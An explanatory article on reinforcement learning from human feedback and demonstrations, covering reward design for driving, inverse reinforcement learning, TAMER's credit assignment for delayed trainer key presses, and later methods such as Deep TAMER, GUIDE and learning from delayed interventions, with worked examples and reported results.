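# Learning from human reward and from demonstrations: delay, cost and inverse reinforcement learning

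## Why would a machine need a person to supply its reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward that scores what it has just done, and changes its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. A video game already keeps score, so its score can serve as the reward. Most tasks outside games have no score, so somebody has to provide one.

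An engineer usually supplies the reward by writing a formula before learning starts. When nobody can write a good formula, people have to supply the reward in another way. A person can watch the program and reward or punish it as it acts, or perform the task and let the program work out the goal. Both methods spare the engineer from putting the goal into numbers, but they make the program depend on someone who takes time to react, costs money and sometimes judges the same thing differently.

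### Driving as a decision problem

Highway driving shows what the reward has to do. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a simple highway simulator. The learner's car travels at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, and the learner chooses one of five actions ten times a second. Three steer the car into the left, middle or right lane, and two take it off the road to the left or right, where it drives parallel to the lanes. The car cannot slow down, so leaving the road is sometimes the only way to avoid a collision.

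A *state*, written s, describes the situation at one moment, here which lane the car is in and where the other cars are. An *action*, a, is one of the five choices. What happens next depends partly on chance, because another driver may or may not pull out, so the model includes *transition probabilities*, which are the probabilities of each next state after each action. The state has to contain everything about the past that helps to predict the future, a requirement that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats as the foundation of all the mathematics that follows. If other cars' speeds matter, a state that records only their positions does not meet this requirement.

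A *policy*, π, is a rule for acting. It gives π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. For example, "keep right, but move to the middle if a car is close ahead" is a policy whose probabilities are all 0 or 1.

The *reward function* R(s, a) attaches a number to each step, perhaps a small positive one for being in the right lane and a large negative one for a crash. A driver cares about more than the next tenth of a second, so the learner tries to maximize the *return*, the sum of rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

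Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. Its effect depends on how long a step lasts. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example in which each step lasts a tenth of a second and γ = 0.95, so the learner looks about two seconds ahead. On this highway, the car travels 50 metres in that time. A crash 20 steps away has 36% of its full weight in the sum, and a crash 100 steps away has 0.6%. At γ = 0 the learner is *myopic*. It picks whatever brings the most immediate reward and ignores the car in front until the step on which they would collide.

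Rewards arrive one step at a time, and the step before a crash can score as well as any other. To choose sensibly the learner needs an estimate of what is coming. The *value* of a state is the return to expect from it under the current policy:

V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

The E stands for the expected value, the average over everything that chance might do. A companion quantity, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking one particular action first and following the policy afterwards:

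Q(s, a) = E[rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

The difference between the two is the *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than what the policy does on average in that state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose the car is in the middle lane and closing on a slower car. In this state its policy moves right 60% of the time and stays in its lane 40%. Moving right has an expected return of 8, and staying has one of 3. The value of the state is then 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6, so moving right has an advantage of 8 − 6 = +2 and staying has one of 3 − 6 = −3. A learner that shifts its policy towards actions with positive advantage will do better.

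Together these make a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. Abbeel and Ng write it as the list (S, A, T, γ, D, R): the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, the discount factor, the starting-state probabilities, and the reward function. These six determine the best achievable value of every state. A policy that achieves those values can then be computed, although exact computation is infeasible for large tasks. The theory does not specify where R comes from.

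### The trouble with writing the reward down

Abbeel and Ng list what a driver weighs up on a highway: a safe following distance, the kerb, pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight liking for the middle lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often. Each of these is easy to turn into a *feature*, a number between 0 and 1 computed from the state, such as whether the car is in the middle lane. The reward could then be a weighted sum of features:

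R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

where φ₁ to φₖ are the features and w₁ to wₖ the weights. The weights are the difficulty. Somebody has to decide how many lane changes are as bad as one near miss, and the answer has to hold in every state the car might meet. Abbeel and Ng admit that, although they can drive, they do not believe they could state such weights with confidence. They also point out that the goal may be easy to say in English. A driver's true reward might be personal happiness, but a learning algorithm cannot use that until someone expresses happiness as a function of lanes and distances. In practice, they report, engineers adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right.

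Seventeen years later the practice had hardly changed. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed published reward functions for self-driving cars and asked the designers how they had created them. All eight responses described some form of trial and error. For the nine reward functions where they could do the arithmetic, Knox and colleagues compared the total reward for a car that drives well and crashes halfway to its destination with the total for a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the car that crashed the higher total.

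A designer could defend a mild penalty for crashing because a beginner crashes constantly, and if the penalty is large, the learner may correctly learn never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this is a problem but reject keeping the penalty mild. They suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true level as the driving improves. That seems right, but the designer still has to know the true level, which is the number Abbeel and Ng said they could not supply.

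Designing a reward function is also difficult because passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators want different things from the same car. Knox and colleagues found no established way to measure how well a reward function serves any of them. More recent work still relies on the weighted sum. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes it as the typical form, with terms for safety, efficiency and comfort, and cautions that every extra term makes the weights harder to tune and can pull the learner in conflicting directions.

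Abbeel and Ng responded by removing the reward from the model. This leaves (S, A, T, γ, D), an *MDP without reward*, which they write MDP\R. It describes the road, the car and the traffic, but what counts as driving well has to come from a person.

### Reward from watching, reward from demonstrations

The more direct way is *human reward*. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes a framework called TAMER, in which a trainer watches the learner on a screen and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. TAMER learns to predict these signals and picks the action with the highest prediction. Earlier projects had taught tricks to robotic and simulated dogs in a similar way, adapting the clicker method that animal trainers use. Knox and Stone call the signal reinforcement to distinguish it from the reward in an MDP, because it is a person's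 judgement of recent behaviour and may already account for that behaviour's consequences. Like Abbeel and Ng, they start from an MDP\R, but their reason is different. They leave out the reward even when the task has one, so that the trainer alone determines what the learner should do. The trainer needs to recognise good behaviour but doesn't need to be able to produce it, which helps with a robot that has too many joints to operate from a control panel, or a helicopter that only an expert can fly.

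The other way starts from a *demonstration*, a recording of a person doing the task. In 1998 the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed *inverse reinforcement learning*, which asks what reward would explain how someone acts, the reverse of the usual question of how to act to earn a given reward. Ng and Russell (2000) gave three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, with two uses in mind, teaching skilled behaviour to a machine and finding out what an existing natural system is optimizing. Abbeel and Ng took up the teaching use in 2004 under the name *apprenticeship learning*. They assume that the expert is trying, not always successfully, to maximize a sum of known features with unknown weights, and their algorithm searches for a policy that does about as well as the expert on that sum. They compare this to a driving lesson, in which a parent shows a teenager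 how to drive rather than stating a reward function.

A learner with demonstrations could also skip the reward. In *behavioural cloning*, it learns to map states to the expert's actions by ordinary supervised learning on the recording. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues note in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) that the learner can do this without ever acting in the environment, whereas most inverse methods have to solve a full reinforcement learning problem repeatedly.

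The argument for inferring a reward, despite the extra work, is that it describes the expert's goal, which should still apply in situations the recording does not contain. Traffic is never the same twice, so a car that retraced the expert's path would soon hit something. A cloned policy reacts to its current state, but it has learned only from the expert's recorded actions, which may be a poor guide in unfamiliar traffic. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) likewise presents inverse reinforcement learning as the approach that generalizes better. But it adds that several reward functions can lead to the same best policy, so demonstrations alone cannot settle which of them the expert had. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore generalizes better only if the learner picks a reward that still works when the traffic changes.

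People can also supply a *preference comparison* by looking at two pieces of the learner's behaviour and saying which is better. This is easier than scoring. Knox and colleagues observe that people find it hard to score whole drives consistently but can sometimes easily tell that one drive was better than another.

### What "slow" and "costly" can mean

Complaints about the slowness or expense of human reward run together four different problems.

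One difficulty is the trainer's *reaction time*. Knox and Stone assume that no trainer can respond to an event in less than 0.2 seconds. In that time the car on the simulated highway covers five metres and moves two steps further on, so a key press meant for a swerve arrives during a later action. Even if the trainer's judgement is good, the learner has to work out which action it applies to.

*Inattention* leaves the learner without a signal. If the trainer presses nothing for a minute, the driving may have been unremarkable, the trainer may have been looking at a phone, or the trainer may have been satisfied and left. The lack of signal is the same in all three cases, so TAMER learns nothing from those steps instead of treating them as a score of zero.

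Sometimes even a quick, attentive trainer cannot judge an action because its outcome is not yet known. A doctor who gives a patient a new drug in a clinical trial cannot tell that day whether it worked. Driving has a milder version of this problem, since much of what makes a trip good or bad, such as whether the car arrived, becomes clear only at the end. Knox and Stone left tasks with delayed results for future work.

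The last problem is the *price* of labour or tests. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) describes a hypothetical trial of two cheap treatments in which each additional patient costs £5,000, because doctors have to evaluate whether the treatment worked. After 200 patients, the two treatments look almost equally good. At some point another evaluation is not worth £5,000, but a standard learning algorithm doesn't account for this price and would keep using evaluations as if they were free. Demonstrations also cost money, because a skilled person has to spend time producing them.

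The four problems can occur together, and a remedy for one may make another worse. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, point out that keeping a person on call to give rewards without delay is expensive. Paying a trainer to watch constantly reduces the gaps in feedback but raises the wage bill, and the trainer still takes at least 0.2 seconds to react. Research has mostly addressed the problems one at a time. Krueger and colleagues study a learner that pays a fee each time it observes a reward, but they assume the reward appears immediately. Knox and Stone allow for delay in the trainer's key presses but treat them as free.

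## How does a learner tell which action a late reward was about?

TAMER handles a late key press by dividing the reward among recent actions according to how likely each was to have prompted it. It estimates those likelihoods from Knox and Stone's assumed distribution of trainer reaction times. This rule is part of a simple learning loop and depends on trainers judging behaviour in a particular way.

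### The learning loop

The name stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. Knox and Stone suppose that the trainer has a function H(s, a) in mind, the reward he or she would give for action a in state s. The program cannot observe H, so it builds an estimate, written Ĥ. On every time step it does four things:

1. It adds up the key presses since the previous step, positive and negative, into one number, h.
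2. If h is not zero, it compares h with the reward that Ĥ predicted and adjusts Ĥ to reduce the difference.
3. It reads the new state and computes Ĥ(s, a) for every available action.
4. It takes the action with the highest prediction and waits for the next step.

The adjustment is ordinary supervised learning, in which a program fits a model to labelled examples. Each example is a state and an action, and its label is the trainer's number. Knox and Stone use a weighted sum of features, w₁φ₁(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a). The driving reward whose weights Abbeel and Ng could not state has the same form, but here the weights are learned from the trainer's key presses. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes TAMER as reward replacement because it uses predicted human reward instead of the task's own reward.

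The model has to include the action as well as the state. *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) reports that a model based on states alone produced no appreciable learning. With such a model, the trainer's presses would have to rank all the states correctly, whereas with a model that includes actions, they only have to rank the best action highest in each state.

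Most reinforcement learners occasionally try a random action in case it turns out better than expected. TAMER usually doesn't need to, because a trainer who dislikes an action punishes it until its predicted reward falls below that of some other action, and the learner switches. This fails when the trainer doesn't know that a better action exists. For example, a trainer who has never thought of leaving the road to avoid a crash will not teach the learner to do so.

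The first paper on the method, *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), treats a step without a key press as an unlabelled example and skips it. Counting silence as zero reward could ruin a good policy. Suppose Ĥ predicts +0.8 for keeping right, and the trainer is satisfied and leaves. Every further step would pull the prediction towards zero, and the learner would gradually forget what it had learned. The drawback of skipping these steps is that the learner learns nothing when a trainer withholds praise to show disapproval.

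### Why the learner can ignore the future

TAMER is myopic (γ = 0), but it can still avoid a collision if the trainer looks ahead. A trainer who sees the car closing on slower traffic can press the negative key well before a crash, and TAMER then predicts a low reward for staying in that lane.

Knox, Fasel and Stone use checkers as an example. A coded reward is typically zero until somebody wins, so the learner has to work out which earlier moves deserve the credit. A human trainer can object to a bad move at once, even if it loses no pieces, because the trainer knows where it leads. Human reward is therefore closer to Q(s, a), the long-run value of an action, than to the reward R(s, a) in an MDP. They claim only that trainers take long-term effects into account, not that they calculate a discounted sum.

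If that is right, adding up future human rewards would count the same consequences repeatedly, so the learner can take the action with the highest predicted immediate reward. Knox and Stone say that a reinforcement learning algorithm could use H as its reward function, but that this would add unnecessary computation because H already determines a policy. They later tested learners with γ above 0 in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014).

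The predictions also don't have to match the trainer's numbers. Ideally, for any two actions in the same state,

Ĥ(s, a₁) > Ĥ(s, a₂) exactly when H(s, a₁) > H(s, a₂)

A learner that ranks the actions correctly behaves as it would with H itself. This matters when feedback is scarce, because a few small adjustments can put the actions in the right order long before the learner's predictions converge.

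Knox, Fasel and Stone present the idea that human reward is a full judgement as a conjecture about people. *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2013) separates it into two assumptions, that trainers consider the long-term impact of what they see and that their feedback is delayed only by the time it takes to form and communicate a judgement. A doctor in a clinical trial, who has to wait for the drug to work, satisfies neither. Trainers may also raise their standards as the learner improves, so Knox and Stone recommend a model that can keep changing with new feedback.

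### Dividing one key press among several steps

*Credit assignment* is the problem of deciding which earlier actions a reward was about. It hardly arises in Tetris, because the program places less than one piece a second and the trainer has time to respond to each placement. Knox and Stone found that people could label individual actions when steps came several seconds apart, but not when there were several steps a second.

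For faster tasks they needed to know how long people take to react, so they used a 1984 study by William Hockley. His subjects searched a display of items, made a judgement about it and pressed a button, much as a trainer does. Their response times had a minimum, a peak a little later and a long tail of slow responses. With more items to search, the whole distribution moved later, including the fastest responses. In a second task, where subjects searched their memory, the fastest responses stayed about the same and the tail grew longer. These results suggest that the right delay distribution depends on what the trainer is looking at.

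Given a delay distribution, the credit rule follows from one question: how likely is it that the press was about this step? Call the moment of the press time 0 and count backwards. Step i began tᵢ seconds before the press and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds before it. The press was about step i if the trainer's delay fell between those two times. If f(x) is the probability density of a delay of x seconds, the step's credit is

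cᵢ = P(tᵢ₋₁ < delay < tᵢ) = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from x = tᵢ₋₁ to x = tᵢ

The steps follow one another without gaps, so the integrals cover the whole distribution and the credits sum to 1. Shorter steps divide the credit from a key press into more pieces but do not change the total.

Knox and Stone used this rule for Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car starts between two steep hills and has to rock back and forth until it has enough momentum to reach the top. Steps last about 150 milliseconds. They assumed that every delay from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds was equally likely and that no other delay was possible. The density is therefore 1/0.4 = 2.5 inside that range, and a step's credit is 2.5 times the number of seconds it spends there. For a press exactly at the end of a step, the credits are:

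| Steps back | Seconds before the press | Time inside the 0.2–0.6 s range | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.15 | 0 s | 0 |
| 2 | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

The latest step gets nothing, because the trainer could not have reacted to it yet. If the press had come 50 milliseconds later, steps 2 and 3 would have received 0.375 each and step 4 the remaining 0.25.

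To learn from the press, the program first averages the features of the recent steps, using the credits as weights:

F = c₁φ(s₁, a₁) + c₂φ(s₂, a₂) + …

It then compares the reward with the model's prediction for this average and moves the weights to reduce the error:

error = h − w·F

new w = w + α × error × F

Here w·F is the weighted sum of the averaged features, and α is the step size, which sets how much one press can change the model.

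A simplified model has two features, one that equals 1 when the car pushes left and one that equals 1 when it pushes right. The real program computed its features from the car's position and speed. Both weights start at 0, and α is 0.2. Over the last four steps, the car pushed left twice and then right twice. The trainer liked the left pushes and now presses the positive key, so h = +1.

The two left pushes are steps 4 and 3, and together they get 0.75 of the credit. The right pushes get the other 0.25. The model predicted 0, so the error is 1. The weight for left rises by 0.2 × 1 × 0.75 = 0.15, and the weight for right by 0.2 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.05. On the next step the car pushes left, as the trainer wanted. If the program had given all the credit to the latest step, it would have raised only the weight for right, and the car would have pushed right.

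If the trainer presses the positive key again after a run of left pushes, the error is 0.85 because the model already predicts 0.15. The weight for left rises to 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.32.

The right push still gained 0.05 by mistake. Such mistakes should fade over many presses, as long as the actions surrounding the one the trainer means vary. If two actions always occur together, the rule cannot separate them.

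The calculation also assumes that each press is about one action in one state. Knox and Stone accept that this will sometimes be false, but expect little harm because several steps share the credit anyway. That is plausible in Mountain Car, where a trainer may well be judging a whole run of pushes in one direction.

Before settling on the uniform range for Mountain Car, Knox, Fasel and Stone proposed a curve closer to Hockley's data, a gamma(2.0, 0.28) distribution, which rises quickly to a peak and then falls slowly. They take 0.3 seconds as the fastest possible response. If the curve starts there, the last six 150-millisecond steps, from most recent to oldest, get credits of 0, 0, 0.10, 0.19, 0.19 and 0.15. Older steps share the remaining 0.37, whereas the uniform rule would give them nothing. They also suggest fitting the curve to each trainer by first timing that person on a visual search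 task.

Later versions of TAMER give each step its own label. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this label as the sum of the step's shares of every reward that might have been about it. If two positive presses give a step shares of 0.25 and 0.375, its label is 0.625.

Knox, Stone and Breazeal used this kind of rule in 2013 to train a wheeled robot called Nexi, with delays between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds. Knox taught it five behaviours, such as approaching an object or turning away from it, but the program sometimes assigned rewards to the wrong action. It measured the delay from the moment it chose an action, while the trainer reacted to the robot's movement, which became visible slightly later. The researchers made each action last 1.5 or 2.5 seconds to give the trainer time to see and judge it.

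### Tetris and Mountain Car

In their 2009 experiments, Knox and Stone used tasks that already had a score. They used the score to measure performance but hid it from the learner. They asked the trainers to aim for the highest possible score and told them nothing about the features or the learning algorithm.

Nine people trained programs to play Tetris. Five had a background in artificial intelligence and four had no technical background. The program chose where each piece would land from the legal placements. It evaluated a placement by how it changed 22 features of the board, including the heights of the columns and the number of covered holes. The program had to choose its next move before it received feedback on the last one, so it could make a bad placement twice before the trainer's objection took effect.

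After two practice runs, the trainers' learners cleared an average of 65.89 lines in their third game. The best comparable earlier learner needed 120 games to reach 50 lines. Knox and Stone also tried Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm that estimates Q(s, a) from the task's reward, but it reached only about 30 lines after hundreds of games.

Policy search methods, which try out whole policies over many games and keep changes that improve the score, eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines. One cleared 586,103 lines after 3,000 games, nearly 9,000 times TAMER's figure, although it had learned nothing in its first 500 games. These results come from separate publications, but the differences are too large for small variations in set-up to explain.

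Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought they could not improve the player further. In their 2008 paper, Knox and Stone suspect that the learning rule, which made small adjustments of a constant size, and perhaps the features limited the player, so the trainers' knowledge of Tetris may not have been the limit. A weighted sum of the features can describe an excellent Tetris policy, as the policy search results show, but it may not be flexible enough to predict a person's reward.

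In Mountain Car, where the program had to divide credit between steps, nineteen people trained learners for three runs of 20 episodes each. Knox and Stone treated the first run as practice and combined the other two. The score was −1 for every step until the car reached the top. They compared these learners with two Sarsa(λ) learners, one tuned for the best total score over the first 3 episodes and the other for the best total over 20.

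On average, TAMER did better than the first Sarsa learner throughout. It beat the second for five episodes, then performed about equally well. TAMER also had the better total over the whole run. Learners with the five best trainers consistently beat both Sarsa learners, while those with the five worst did somewhat worse than the Sarsa learner tuned for 20 episodes. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

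Knox and Stone tuned each Sarsa learner through at least fifty rounds of adjustments and did not count those trials against it, which favoured Sarsa in these comparisons. They also picked the best and worst trainers from the same runs they plotted, so luck probably widened the gap between the groups. They did not train a Mountain Car learner without the credit rule, so the experiment cannot show how much the rule contributed.

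Knox and Stone concluded that TAMER reaches a good policy in fewer trials, but that well-tuned autonomous learners eventually perform better. The Tetris results strongly support both claims. The Mountain Car results support the first, but the autonomous learner only matched TAMER in the end. Knox and Stone suggested using human reward to guide early learning and the task's own reward to refine the result.

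### Learning from images

Both experiments relied on features chosen by hand. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) wanted the learner to work directly from the screen of the Atari game Bowling. Each state consisted of the two latest screens, or 51,200 pixel values. The researchers replaced the weighted sum with a deep neural network, a model with many adjustable parameters arranged in layers.

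Fifteen minutes of key presses are not enough to train a large network from scratch. So before collecting any feedback, Warnell and colleagues used images from random play to train most of the network to compress each screen into 100 numbers and reconstruct the screen from them. The trainer's feedback then only had to adjust a small network that predicted the reward for each action from those numbers.

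TAMER learned only once from each key press. Deep TAMER stored every press with the actions that might have prompted it, and learned from the stored presses every 10 steps. Trainers pressed a key about once every 25 steps, so most of the learning came from reusing earlier presses.

Another change concerned how the program used the credits. The original TAMER compares the reward with the weighted average of its predictions, while Deep TAMER compares it with each prediction separately:

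TAMER: (h − Σ cᵢĤ(sᵢ, aᵢ))²

Deep TAMER: Σ cᵢ(h − Ĥ(sᵢ, aᵢ))²

In the Mountain Car example, the credits for three steps are 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375. Suppose the reward is 1 and a model predicts 4 for the first step and 0 for the other two. Its error is zero under the TAMER formula, because 0.25 × 4 = 1. Under the Deep TAMER formula, which compares each prediction with the reward separately, the error is 0.25 × 9 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 3. Warnell and colleagues thought the separate comparison better matched the idea that a reward applies to individual actions, but they did not test this change on its own.

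Nine people each played two games of Bowling, practised for 10 minutes, and then spent 15 minutes training a learner to play. On average, the learners outscored their trainers after 7 minutes and an expert human player by the end. Six of the nine trainers produced a learner that played better than they did. The original TAMER, which used a linear model and was trained by nine other people, failed to learn the game from pixels. Two deep reinforcement learning algorithms also failed in the same time, and published results for such algorithms were poor even after days of training.

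Warnell and colleagues also used Bowling to test the assumed delays. They used a uniform distribution from 0.2 to 4 seconds, which at 20 steps a second spreads a key press over 76 steps. In a small comparison, learners with this distribution did better than learners with gamma(2.0, 0.28), which is based on reaction times alone. The researchers attribute this to the trainers, who tended to wait for the pins to fall and pressed a key 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin they were judging. The uniform distribution gives 53% of the credit to that interval, and the gamma distribution gives it less than 2%.

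### Later tests with more trainers

Deep TAMER's results come from one game and a small group of trainers. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) recruited 50 people with no training in the tasks or algorithms. It compared its method with an improved version of Deep TAMER that could choose from a continuous range of actions. On a modified Bowling game, all the methods performed similarly, including a reinforcement learner with no human help. In two harder games, finding treasure in a maze and chasing a moving opponent, GUIDE's success rate was up to 40 percentage points higher than Deep TAMER's.

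GUIDE handles delay more simply. Trainers move a mouse pointer up and down a scale throughout the session, and the program matches each rating with what the learner was doing a fixed time earlier, 2 seconds for Bowling and 1 second for the maze games. Zhang and colleagues chose these delays by trying the tasks themselves. In the credit rule, a fixed delay puts the whole delay distribution at a single point, so one step gets all the credit.

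GUIDE's lead cannot be attributed to its fixed delay alone, because GUIDE also used the game's own reward and looked ahead with γ = 0.99, while Deep TAMER used only human reward and γ = 0. Deep TAMER's delay settings may also have hurt it. In the maze games, it assumed delays of 0.2 to 1 second. If trainers took about a second to respond, as GUIDE's setting implies, most of the credit went to actions that came after the one they meant. But trainers used different controls for the two methods, so their delays may have differed.

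Even with perfect timing, the labels may conflict. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, plotted the feedback from the same 50 trainers with similar pieces of behaviour close together. In the two maze games, similar behaviour often had very different ratings. Ji and Chen suggest that people reward exploration early in training and expect more later. A model fitted to all the ratings at once then has to average conflicting ones.

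One remedy was to compare ratings only within 5-second windows. Each window contains 10 ratings, which make 45 pairs, and the program learns which behaviour in each pair the trainer rated higher. It treats ratings that differ by less than 5% of the scale as ties. When the original feedback was good, this trained better learners than fitting the ratings directly. Combining the models from many trainers made the method work well with weaker feedback too.

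The best range of delays remains uncertain. *Feedback Manipulation Regularization* (2026), which adds human feedback to learning from recorded demonstrations, tested credit windows of 300, 600 and 1,000 milliseconds on a navigation task. The average success rates were 0.688, 0.708 and 0.758, but the standard deviations were all above 0.4, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

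## What happens when the person reacts late or the outcome comes later?

TAMER's credit rule works only if the trainer judges each piece of behaviour within a short and fairly predictable time. Knox and Stone left open what to do when results come later or the trainer cannot see some of the behaviour.

With the range of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds used for Mountain Car, the rule fails if a tired trainer takes a full second to press the key. The step the trainer meant, the seventh one back, gets no credit. The credit goes to later steps, and if the car has changed direction since, the press teaches the opposite of what the trainer wanted. A wider range avoids this but weakens the signal. With Deep TAMER's range of 0.2 to 4 seconds, the right 150-millisecond step would get only about 4% of the credit. A fixed time shift, as in GUIDE or the 2017 algorithm COACH, is wrong whenever the trainer's reaction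 time changes.

A trainer's delay can also depend on what the learner is doing. If the trainer looks away during a dull stretch and looks up when there is a crash, their feedback will be most delayed for the most important mistakes.

### Late, rare and wrong feedback

*DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) studied several of these problems by replacing the trainer with a program. The learner had to get through a maze on an 8-by-8 grid. The program gave +1 for a move that brought the learner closer to the goal and −1 for any other move. Its feedback came immediately 30% of the time, one step late 60% of the time and two steps late 10% of the time. The learner was not told these probabilities and treated the three delays as equally likely. In some runs the program gave feedback less often, and in others it stopped after 30 episodes.

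The learner kept two estimates. One was Deep TAMER's prediction of human reward, Ĥ. The other was Q̂, an estimate of long-term return that a standard algorithm, the deep Q-network (DQN), learned from the maze's own reward. The learner chose the action with the highest value of

α_q Q̂(s, a) + α_h Ĥ(s, a)

Both weights started at 1, but the program multiplied α_h by 0.9999 after every step, halving it about every 6,900 steps. Human feedback therefore guided the early exploration, and the task's reward gradually became the main influence.

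Arakawa and colleagues compared DQN-TAMER with Deep TAMER, with a plain DQN, and with a DQN that added the feedback to the task's reward. Adding the feedback helped when there was no delay. With delay, the benefit disappeared, which is unsurprising because this method credits the latest action, and the feedback was about that action only 30% of the time. Every method that used feedback did worse when it was rarer, especially Deep TAMER. Deep TAMER also stopped improving once the feedback ended, while DQN-TAMER continued to learn from the maze's reward. DQN-TAMER did best overall, both in the maze and in a second task where a taxi had to collect and deliver a passenger. But unlike the DQN with added feedback, it both modelled the delay and kept the two estimates separate, so the comparison does not show how much each change contributed.

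To test the effect of wrong feedback, the researchers trained a small robot car with a person's facial expressions. A camera system counted a happy face as +1 and expressions such as anger or sadness as −1, and it got the sign wrong about 15% of the time. The car still learned its maze. Random errors like these are fairly harmless because they don't change which actions get the higher average label. An action that should get +1 averages 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70, and one that should get −1 averages −0.70. Delay can do more harm because it can consistently attach praise to the wrong action.

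A later survey, *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), calls DQN-TAMER's gains slight and questions whether simulated feedback represents real people, who tend to give more praise than criticism. The simulated delays were also short and unrelated to what was happening in the maze, and recent experiments with people suggest that real delays are different.

### People who take control late

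In many robot experiments, the person takes the controls when the robot goes wrong instead of scoring it. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot arm through three tasks. They tended to step in when its progress stalled, so the timing of their interventions gave information about how the task was going. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) found that the timing of an intervention helps a robot infer early what the person wants, but adds little information about the finer constraints of the task.

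Waiting has a cost, however. Suppose a car drifts off its path and the supervisor grabs the wheel just before it hits a tree. The recording teaches the car how to avoid a tree at the last moment, but not how to stay on the path. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, measured this effect in Humanoid, a simulation of a walking human body. People find the body too hard to control, so the researchers used a scripted expert, which also let them set the delay precisely. They trained the same algorithm on three equally large sets of interventions:

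| Delay before the expert took over | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Low | 4165 |
| Average | 3714 |
| High | 3343 |

The algorithm was HG-DAgger, a standard method that applies behavioural cloning to the actions the expert takes during each intervention. High delay cut its reward by a fifth and roughly tripled the rate of early terminations.

Zhu and colleagues' remedy starts from a model of why people wait. They suppose that the expert has a private cost c*(s, a) for every action and adds up the costs over a window of the last w steps. The expert takes over when the total passes a threshold:

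c*(sₜ₋w, aₜ₋w) + … + c*(sₜ, aₜ) > α

If each step of a slow drift has a cost of 0.1, an expert with α = 1 intervenes after 11 steps and one with α = 2 after 21. Both intervene immediately after an error with a cost of 5. A distracted or trusting supervisor has a high α.

The learner cannot observe α, so the researchers ask the expert about each intervention afterwards. People are poor at estimating exact delays, so the expert chooses one of four labels:

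1. The car had made a minor mistake, such as a small deviation.
2. It had made a serious mistake, such as one that would cause a crash within 10 steps.
3. It was about to crash unless somebody acted immediately.
4. It had already crashed, or the expert was too late to prevent it.

These labels record how bad things had become, not how many seconds had passed, which is easier to judge in hindsight.

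The learner uses the labels to compare segments of driving. Suppose segment A ended in an intervention at level 2, and segment B passed without one while the expert's threshold was 1. A's total cost must then be above 2 and B's can be at most 1, so A was worse. If A had led to an intervention at level 1 and B had passed at level 3, B might have been the worse of the two, and the learner would draw no conclusion. From many such pairs it fits a cost function c(s, a), using a formula that is also common for preference comparisons:

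P(A is worse than B) = e^C(A) / (e^C(A) + e^C(B))

C is the sum of the estimated costs over a segment. With totals of 3 and 1, the probability is 0.88. Training adjusts the estimated costs until pairs known to differ get probabilities close to 1. The learner also needs some examples with a known cost, so the program adds random errors to the expert's actions and sets the cost of each altered action to the size of its error. It then trains the policy to copy the expert where there are expert actions and to keep the estimated cost low everywhere else. The car can therefore learn that drifting is bad even if nobody has shown it how to correct a drift early.

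The researchers tested this with human experts on a simulated four-lane highway. A run ended early if the car left the road, drove on the wrong side or hit another vehicle.

| Method | Distance (simulator units) | Early terminations |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 85% |
| Preference comparisons | 513 | 83% |
| Delay-aware method | 928 | 34% |
| The same, with noisy delay labels | 706 | 58% |
| The same, without extra unsupervised runs | 833 | 50% |

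The noisy labels were the thresholds the researchers had asked the experts to aim for, instead of the ones the experts reported afterwards. Using these labels removed about half of the improvement in distance. The full method also learned from crashes in runs that nobody supervised, which HG-DAgger cannot use, so the last row matters for a fair comparison. Without those runs, the lead is smaller but still large.

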